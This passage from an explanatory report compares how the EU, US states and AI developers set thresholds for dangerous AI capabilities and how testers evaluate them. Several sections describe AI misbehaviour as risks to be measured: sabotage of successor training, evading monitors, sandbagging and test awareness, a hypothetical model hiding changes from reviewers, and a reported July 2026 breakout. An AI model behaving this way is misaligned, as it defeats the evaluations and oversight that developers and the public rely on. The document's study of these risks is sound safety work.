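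However, a provider could use the rebuttal for a model that is still dangerous. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models," and the Commission reads this as a moving standard. A provider could therefore argue that its model lags behind the most advanced ones, even though a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent remains just as dangerous after a competitor releases a better one.

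The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Its Q&A on the Act lists capability evaluations, number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria, and adds that autonomy can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. Designation could therefore cover a capable distilled model that falls below the compute threshold. A provider with new reasons can request a reassessment six months after designation, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as having systemic risk.

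Both routes apply only to general-purpose models. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Even above that threshold, it excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or modeling the weather. By the same reasoning, a model that could only design viral proteins would probably be excluded, however dangerous its designs. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the Act may also cover general-purpose models that a company never releases publicly.

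The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, and governments and experts have pressed for a change. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review was among its priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10^25 when the rules became enforceable on August 2, 2026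 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

Raising the threshold would exempt less capable models from the extra duties, but it would exclude more distilled models too. The case for raising it is stronger if the Commission is ready to designate dangerous models that fall below it.

### Compute and revenue in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters would exceed this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer." A "large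 frontier developer," which has heavier duties, is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act at first measured spending instead of revenue. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of compute. For a model distilled from one of these, it set a threshold of $5 million, which addressed the problem of small but capable copies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California in using 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

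Revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is, because a well-funded startup can train a frontier model before it earns anything. California applies its lighter set of rules to such a company. Revenue does show whether a company can afford compliance staff and outside audits, so it is a reasonable basis for deciding who should bear a duty.

### The EU's separate high-risk category

The AI Act also has a category of "high-risk AI systems," which is easy to confuse with models that have systemic risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

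The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also have a listed use in one of eight sensitive areas, including education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A simple program that grades school exams can therefore be high-risk even though it could never cause mass casualties. A frontier model might have systemic risk without being part of any high-risk system.

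The draft makes it harder for providers to avoid the category just by adding a line to their terms of service. When a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer won't help if the provider's examples or marketing promote the uses it rules out.

Under the rules for products, a component can also count as a safety component because its failure would endanger people, even if its purpose has nothing to do with safety. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The system is a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. A system that schedules the heating is not, because its failure would only leave people cold or with a higher bill.

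This approach works better for accidents in a known setting than for misuse. The draft separates intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse," which by definition falls outside the intended purpose.

The guidelines are not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for products.

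### Tiers by autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute's proposal of February 2025 would classify AI systems by how many of three traits they are strong in, instead of by lists of uses. A system is strong in *autonomy* if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex actions in the world without significant human oversight. It is strong in *generality* if it has a wide scope, performs tasks it was not specifically trained for and can learn new ones. It is strong in *intelligence* if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

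A system's risk tier is the number of strong traits it has, from zero to three. Tier 0 has no requirements, and Tier 1 requires safety audits before deployment. In Tier 2, national authorities must approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level. Tier 3 requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications and will never resist being turned off. Systems that use more than 10^27 operations for training, or more than 10^20 operations per second when running, fall into a further tier and are prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap. The limit on operations per second is one of the few attempts to regulate the computation a system uses when running.

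Counting traits is simple, and having all three is relevant to whether people could lose control of a system. But the count is a poor guide to the risk of misuse, as the pairing of AlphaFold with GPT-3 showed. Tier 2 has a similar mismatch, since it includes both MuZero, which learned to play board games and video games, and OpenAI's o3, which could answer doctoral-level science questions.

Frontier models now work through long tasks with little supervision, so many would probably count as strong in all three traits and fall into Tier 3, the top tier. Nobody can yet produce the required proof for a neural network of that size, which would make Tier 3 a ban for now. Some supporters may want that, but a filter that leads straight to a ban has to be far more accurate than one that leads to further testing.

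An earlier scheme from the institute, published in 2023, paired compute thresholds of 10^26 and 10^27 with descriptions of harm adapted from Anthropic's safety levels. One trigger was a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. Judging that risk is harder than counting a system's traits, but it would distinguish MuZero from a model that can help make a weapon.

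## Writing the thresholds that mark a system as dangerous

A capability threshold describes what testers should look for once a filter has picked out a model for closer examination. Most thresholds are only a sentence or two long, and a difference of a few words can determine whether a model meets one.

### From a harm to a threshold

Writing a threshold means choosing a harm, tracing the path that leads to it, finding the step that now stops most people, and describing the capability that would remove that obstacle.

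Choosing which harms a threshold covers includes deciding how large they must be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the minimum at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would therefore count under the second framework but not the first. Anthropic no longer gives a number. Version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" to refer to harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems.

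The path comes next. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 90 percent chance of managing ideation, 50 percent for acquisition, 2 percent for magnification, 20 percent for formulation and 50 percent for release:

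0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100

A model that guaranteed success at ideation would raise the overall chance of success only to 1 in 1,000. A model that raised the chance of success at magnification from 2 to 40 percent would raise the overall chance to about 1 in 56. A threshold based on ideation would flag almost every chatbot but detect very little of the danger, so people writing thresholds should look for the stage where most attempts fail.

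The last step is to describe the capability by specifying a user, an amount of help, a baseline and a result. In OpenAI's "High" level for biology, the user is a novice, the help must be "meaningful," the baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and the result is that the novice can create a known biological or chemical threat.

A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising with each new model. If testers compared each model with the chatbots already on sale, each might add only a little to what users could already do, and none would ever cross the threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Users in that world are slightly better equipped, so a model must be slightly more capable to cross the threshold.

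Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its levels at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. In version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes, wrote threat scenarios for each, and identified the capabilities an attacker would need. The scenarios covered state and non-state actors with high or low skill. Meta set its thresholds by how far AI would "uniquely enable" a scenario. On a strict reading, a model that made an already possible attack ten times easier would not meet these thresholds.

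In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it called significantly more rigorous. The new framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, and again identifies specific catastrophes in each domain.

### OpenAI's five tests

Developers can't write thresholds for every ability that might conceivably do harm. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates passes five tests, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

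1. *Plausible:* someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable:* tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe:* a plausible threat model leads to harm above OpenAI's floor.
4. *Net new:* people could not bring about the same outcome with the tools and resources of about 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable:* the harm is felt at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

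Helping a novice make a known pathogen meets all five of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a dangerous capability. The harm is plausible because the five stages of creating a biological threat give a causal path to it. It is measurable because OpenAI has tests for each stage, including questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory work. It is severe because an infectious agent could kill thousands. Experts could already make such agents in 2021, but the harm still counts as new because the fourth criterion includes outcomes that are new for "that threat actor" or at that cost. The harm also meets the fifth criterion, since nobody can reverse an infection that has already spread through a city.

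Nuclear weapons would easily meet the severity criterion, but OpenAI has trouble measuring how much a model helps with them. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and OpenAI says nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI therefore made nuclear and radiological capabilities a *research category*, an area where it is still developing threat models and tests. Other research categories include self-replication and *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use.

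OpenAI removed persuasion, one of its original categories, in April 2025. It explained that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria or its definition of severe harm, and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It also mentioned its support for state laws on labeling the origin of AI content. OpenAI still bans using its products for political manipulation and investigates influence operations, but it does so outside this framework.

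OpenAI did not go through the tests one at a time, but it is easy to see which ones persuasion may not meet. Propagandists could already reach millions of people in 2021, though at greater cost. The effects of propaganda usually build up slowly, which gives opponents time to respond. A tester can measure whether a conversation changes someone's opinion, but that is very different from measuring thousands of deaths.

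In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument for removing persuasion unconvincing. He pointed to the company's earlier "Critical" threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He also gave the argument to o3, one of OpenAI's models, and its output recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI is thinking of harms that are "mundane and reversible," and he doesn't expect the threat to stay that way.

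The two sides are mostly describing different levels of ability. OpenAI's decision is reasonable for familiar influence campaigns. But a model that could convince almost anyone could also convince a laboratory technician to release a pathogen, or an engineer to turn off the monitoring, and so cause severe and irreversible harm. The main obstacle is measurement, since no ethical experiment could come close to testing this ability. OpenAI gave difficulty of measurement as its reason for making nuclear weapons a research category, so persuasion would fit in that category too.

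Google has kept a critical level for harmful manipulation and labels the level exploratory. A model reaches it by systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. OpenAI's Governance Framework also lists harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is likely to work better than testing beforehand.

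Mowshowitz raises a broader problem with the five tests. A danger that nobody has imagined cannot pass them, because they begin by requiring an identified causal path. OpenAI's first framework treated "unknown unknowns" as a separate category of threat, whereas the current approach is to revise the framework once a new danger becomes known.

### The current levels compared

OpenAI has two levels in each tracked category. "High" capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while "Critical" ones create a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. Anthropic has four thresholds and does not rank them.

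Google has *critical capability levels* for severe harm and, since April 2026, *tracked capability levels* for harm that is significant but not severe. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definition of the critical levels to focus on the threats that most needed strict governance, so the tracked levels cover some of the threats that fall below them. The word "tracked" can mislead readers comparing companies, because OpenAI uses it for a whole domain and Google uses it for a lower level within a domain.

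| Domain | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Novices can create known threats | Experts can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can make a biological threat without human help | Significant help with known weapons for people with basic training; separately, a substitute for scarce experts in novel ones | Help for actors with low to medium resources, with a tracked and a critical level |
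| Cyberattack | Removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale | Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or runs novel attacks, without human help | No threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Equivalent to a strong engineering assistant for every researcher | Superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time | Replaces all research staff within five times the cost, or doubles the pace of progress | Progress well above historical rates, or full automation of a research team |
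| Harmful action by the system | No tracked category | No tracked category | Plausible sabotage by a widely trusted system | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness |

### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the lower level of danger in much the same way, as a system that could help a person with modest training make a known weapon they could not make alone. They differ more on the higher level.

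A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the pathogens that US health authorities rank as most dangerous, which are deadly and spread easily. It also reaches that level if it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesizing a biological threat through connected equipment, without human intervention. The second criterion does not require a new pathogen, so a model that automated the production of an already regulated one would qualify.

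A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a hard-to-recruit expert, from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic estimates that such experts number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programs. The weapon must also be capable of consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. In 2025 Anthropic had a threshold based on help to moderately resourced state weapons programs, so both the assumed attacker and the task have changed.

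Google's critical level for this domain, which also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale." Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack killing 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, it would add 20 expected deaths a year. An assessor could call this severe because the attack would kill 10,000 people, or not severe because the increase is only 20 expected deaths a year. Google could remove the ambiguity by stating how large the event must be and how much its probability must rise.

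### Cyberattack

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a large scale. It might do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating only the work of finding and exploiting useful flaws.

A model with tools reaches the Critical level if, without human intervention, it develops working exploits for previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems. It also qualifies if it devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Testers have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened". OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September 2026.

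Of OpenAI's three High thresholds, the cyber threshold is the only one that the company's table links to safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI requires before large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, gives this link as a reason for particular concern about how OpenAI worded the threshold. Wording that is too demanding also delays those safeguards.

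Google has one critical level for cyberattacks and recommends only moderately strong protection for the weights of a model that reaches it. It reasons that automated defenses and changes in people's behavior could limit the damage after a theft, so stricter security would probably not be justified.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack capability. The company filters cybersecurity requests to its public models, but the policy does not specify how capable of hacking a model must be before these filters are necessary. Outsiders therefore cannot check the company's decisions against a published threshold.

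### Automation of AI research

The ability to do AI research is dangerous in a less direct way, because a model that speeds up the development of better models could produce the other dangerous capabilities faster than developers can prepare for them.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it has the same effect as giving each OpenAI researcher, working as they did in 2024, a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it can do AI research without people. OpenAI accepts a superhuman research agent as an early sign of this. A later sign would be progress equal to a new generation of models, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024.

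Anthropic's models can also meet its threshold in either of two ways. One is by being able to fully replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost. If those employees cost $200 million a year, AI systems that did all their work for up to $1 billion a year would qualify.

The other route is a doubled pace of progress that plausibly results largely from automated research. Anthropic explains the arithmetic with an example. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace means achieving two years' progress in one:

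9 × 9 = 81

The year's gain must therefore be 81-fold, not 18-fold. Anthropic compares the new pace with the pace it would have expected and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It also warns that doubling researchers' productivity might not double progress, because research depends on other inputs too.

In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its threshold is not crossed when AI assistance only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose a chip shortage would cut progress to threefold a year without AI assistance, and AI assistance brings it back to ninefold. The models have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that if the slowdown continues, progress may stay steady. The drawback is that if chip supply recovered, progress might jump to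 81-fold a year without any improvement in the models' research ability. Anthropic could still act in time if it saw the recovery coming, since its threshold covers a pace it "expects" as well as one it observes.

The companies' figures for pace differ widely. If they measured progress the same way from the same starting point, a threefold speedup would cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's later sign of Critical capability. Google's acceleration level has no figure and applies when a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has risen substantially above historical rates, so Google can confirm it only after the speedup has begun. Google's separate automation level requires a model to do the work of a research team at roughly comparable cost, which is stricter than Anthropic's factor of five.

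### Harmful action by the system itself

Anthropic's remaining threshold depends partly on how people use a model. A system reaches it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is moderately able to pursue goals independently and evade detection. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could, if it aimed to, commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raised the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic's main example is a model that is used throughout an AI company and could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The same model could fall below the threshold if it were deployed only as a public chatbot.

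Google's tracked level covers *situational awareness*, a model's ability to discover and use details of the setting it runs in, and *stealth*, its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. A model with inconclusive test results therefore counts as having reached the level, which it would not if the threshold required a demonstrated ability.

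OpenAI has no tracked category for harmful action by a model itself. It treats long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards as research categories. Its Governance Framework sets three tiers for loss of control, though most remain exploratory. In the middle tier, a model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that was good at deception but poor at most other work would not fit this tier.

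OpenAI and Anthropic both once gave self-replication a larger role. In 2024 Anthropic concluded that the abilities first described in its autonomous replication threshold did not call for stronger safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to further tests. In 2025 OpenAI moved self-replication into the research categories because its threat models were not mature enough.

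Protections that depend on a model's capability level come too late if the developer underestimates that level. The breakout of July 2026 exposed this weakness in thresholds. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In August, OpenAI said that its framework, much of which dates from 2023, no longer suits the systems it is building, and that it was rewriting the framework.

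### How small changes in wording matter

OpenAI describes a novice as someone with "a basic *relevant* technical background." Anthropic refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A civil engineer would fit Anthropic's description but probably not OpenAI's. If a model could guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen but could not teach a civil engineer enough laboratory technique to do the same, it would meet this part of OpenAI's threshold. An assessor at Anthropic would have to decide whether helping only some of the people described is enough.

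Google describes attackers by their resources. Its biological levels would cover a lone microbiologist with little money, but they might exclude a wealthy group with no scientists because it counts as well-resourced, even though the group needs a great deal of technical help.

The amount of help matters as much as who receives it. "Significantly help" covers a wide range of ability, whereas "fully automate" excludes a model that leaves any essential task to a person. If a model could do 95 percent of a research team's work almost instantly but none of the remaining 5 percent, the team could work up to 20 times as fast, yet the model would remain below a threshold of full automation. A second condition based on the pace of research, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, helps to cover such models.

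Thresholds also differ in how much of the path to harm they cover. OpenAI's High level for biology ends once the novice has created the threat, while Anthropic's threshold for known weapons also covers deploying them. In the earlier example, a model that helped only with magnification raised the chance of a complete attack from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 56, because the later stages were difficult but not hopeless. If a novice had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding at release, the same help would barely change the chance of a complete attack. A threshold that ends at creation is more cautious because it ignores the difficulty of release, and that caution is sensible if another tool might soon help with release.

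The word "any" makes Google's automation level unclear. The level applies to a model that can do the work of "any team" of its AI researchers, which could mean at least one team, perhaps a small group with routine tasks, or every team in the company. Models could satisfy the first reading years before the second.

### One model under two frameworks

A hypothetical model shows how these differences combine. Its abilities are invented, and the classifications follow the wording that OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

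| What the model can do | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| It enables a biology graduate to make a known pathogen but gives no help with spreading it, a step at which almost everyone would still fail | High | Probably below the threshold for known weapons |
| It finds and exploits flaws in ordinary business software alone, but needs an expert's guidance against hardened critical systems | High | No threshold |
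| It is as useful to each researcher as a strong mid-career engineer, and AI progress is 1.5 times as fast as before | High | Below the threshold |
| Employees use it throughout the company, it can edit training code, and in tests it sometimes hides changes from reviewers | No tracked category | Probably above the threshold for sabotage |

OpenAI would give this model three High labels. Anthropic would place it above one threshold, for sabotage, which is the only domain where OpenAI has no label. OpenAI would therefore seem stricter by number of labels, but someone concerned mainly about sabotage would consider Anthropic stricter.

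The companies' protections might differ less than their labels. OpenAI's High rating for cybersecurity would require safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, which would address some of the danger of sabotage anyway. Anthropic would probably filter hacking requests even though its policy has no cyber threshold. The difference matters more for biology, because OpenAI would need strong safeguards against misuse before release, while Anthropic's threshold alone would not require them.

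If the model also learned to help spread the pathogen, it would probably cross Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, but its OpenAI label would stay the same. If the pace of AI progress rose from 1.5 to 2 times the old rate, mainly because of automated research, the model would also cross Anthropic's research threshold but would probably stay at High for OpenAI.

A developer can test a draft threshold on invented cases like these before adopting it. If two assessors with the same facts classify a borderline model differently, the wording needs more work, and it is easier to fix before a real model's scheduled release depends on the classification.

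## Testing whether a system has crossed a threshold

Testers can check most capability thresholds only indirectly. For example, they can't let a novice make a nerve agent to find out whether a model helps, so they use safer tasks that require the same skills and judge what the results imply about the real danger.

Anthropic described this testing in detail in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025 until February 2026. It first did a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to be fully tested, and so needed full testing itself. One sign was that the model did as well on automated tests in dangerous fields as one trained with four times the last model's *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The other was that six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and tools had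 built up since the last full test. Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month.

### From a threat model to a set of tasks

Testers identify the step in the threat model where most attackers fail, then look for a safer task that needs the same skill. If novices usually fail at growing a pathogen, testers can ask the model to diagnose a failed culture of a harmless virus, or check whether people can grow the harmless virus with the model's help.

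In its 2025 biological tests of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic measured how well people could plan how to acquire a bioweapon, gave the model long virology tasks and questions that combined text with images, and tested whether the model could get around the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic's policy also required a convincing argument that no untested threat model carried substantial risk.

How hard a task should be depends on what the tester wants to show. An easy task can rule out a danger, because a model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is very unlikely to guide someone through making one, but passing it proves little. To show that a model is dangerous, testers need a task nearly as hard as the real work, and such tasks are slow and expensive to build. Anthropic used an easy task for its AI research thresholds. It would rule out a dangerous level if a model couldn't do a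 wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

### Bringing out what the model can do

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. A low score is reassuring only if testers tried as hard as a real attacker would. Anthropic assumed that attackers might trick a model into ignoring its safety training or steal its weights, so its policy called for tests on versions without that training. Testers also had to consider the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could obtain. At a minimum, they would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

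Testers also have to allow for repeated attempts. Suppose a model completes a task in 2 percent of attempts. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87

A tester who ran the task once would probably record a failure, but an attacker who could recognize a correct answer would have an 87 percent chance of getting one. This difference matters less in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks of laboratory work.

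Developers have sometimes fallen short of this standard. Anthropic (2026) admitted in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers and letting the model reason step by step before answering. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

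### Baselines, warning scores and expert judgment

A score means little without a baseline. For a threshold about novices, the natural baseline is the performance of similar people who have the internet but no AI model. For a threshold about replacing scarce experts, it is the performance of those experts.

Testers also need to notice when a model is approaching the threshold, because safeguards take time to build and the next round of testing may be months away. They therefore set a warning score below the level they consider dangerous. In an invented example, experts average 60 points on a set of laboratory problems, and the developer thinks a model becomes dangerous at about that level. Scores have been rising by 8 points between rounds, and better prompting after release might add another 5, so the developer sets the warning score at 47 to leave room for both.

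The forecast is the weak part of this calculation. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but in October 2024 the company conceded that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence with its existing methods. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Version 2.2 of the policy still called for "informal" forecasts of how far scores would rise before the next tests.

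Experts then have to interpret the results. They can judge whether a plan that earned 70 percent of the marks would work, or whether the missing 30 percent includes a mistake that would ruin it. They can also notice when a test has measured the wrong thing, such as when a model fails because its software tools broke. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff put the results and the experts' interpretation into a report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the decision.

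### What different tests can show

An *automated benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can grade. It is easy to repeat, so developers can run it on many versions of a model and track progress. Benchmarks are most useful for showing that a model lacks some necessary knowledge or has improved since the last version. They reveal much less about whether an inexperienced person could use the answers in practice.

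In *expert red-teaming*, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model. They can follow up a promising answer and discover abilities that no benchmark covers. But the results depend on who the experts are. Specialists can also spot and correct wrong answers, which novices often can't, so expert red-teaming suits thresholds about skilled teams better than those about novices.

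A *controlled uplift trial* measures how much a model helps people by randomly assigning them to work with or without it and comparing how well they do. It matches the wording of most thresholds more closely than the other two methods do, but it is slow and needs many participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring bioweapons. One group had basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other companies it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

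Groups of nine people can reveal only large effects. If individual scores typically vary by 20 points around the average, the group averages must differ by about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Testing only a written plan also leaves out the laboratory work, where many novices would fail.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that laboratory work directly. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous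 biology questions.

The tasks together resembled *reverse genetics*, building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models and five without did so. The table gives the success rates, some of which are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

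| Task | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

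Every interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so none of these differences is statistically significant. But there were signs of modest help. People with AI models grew cells successfully about six days earlier, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

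The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and supplies. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have known enough to recognize bad answers or ask good follow-up questions. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells more clearly than text does.

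The trial was too small to be conclusive. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it on the core tasks. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one continuous project.

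The trial's most important limitation is that its newest models came out in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial is fairly good evidence that models available that summer did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Even a precise result would leave the thresholds open to interpretation, because neither OpenAI's "meaningful" help nor Anthropic's "significantly" specifies whether a 1.4-fold improvement is enough.

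### How tests mislead

A test becomes *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. A model that scores 98 percent on a virology quiz might be slightly or vastly better than its predecessor. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model saturated many of the concrete tests, so concluding that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgment calls. Developers can write harder tests, but writing one that challenges a frontier model may take experts months, and the next model may saturate it too.

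*Contamination* happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out, which makes it look more capable than it is. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty and keeping them private. A much lower score on the new questions suggests that the model had memorized the old ones. Contamination usually causes a false alarm in a danger assessment, whereas weak elicitation can hide a real danger.

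Models can also recognize that they are in a test. A model that identifies a question as a test of bioweapons knowledge might refuse or answer cautiously, and its score would then understate the help it would give a user who disguised the same request. A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case a low score would be poor evidence of low ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its case on misaligned models that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. Testers can make tasks look more like ordinary work and examine the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test.

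### Protecting Claude Opus 4 before the answer was known

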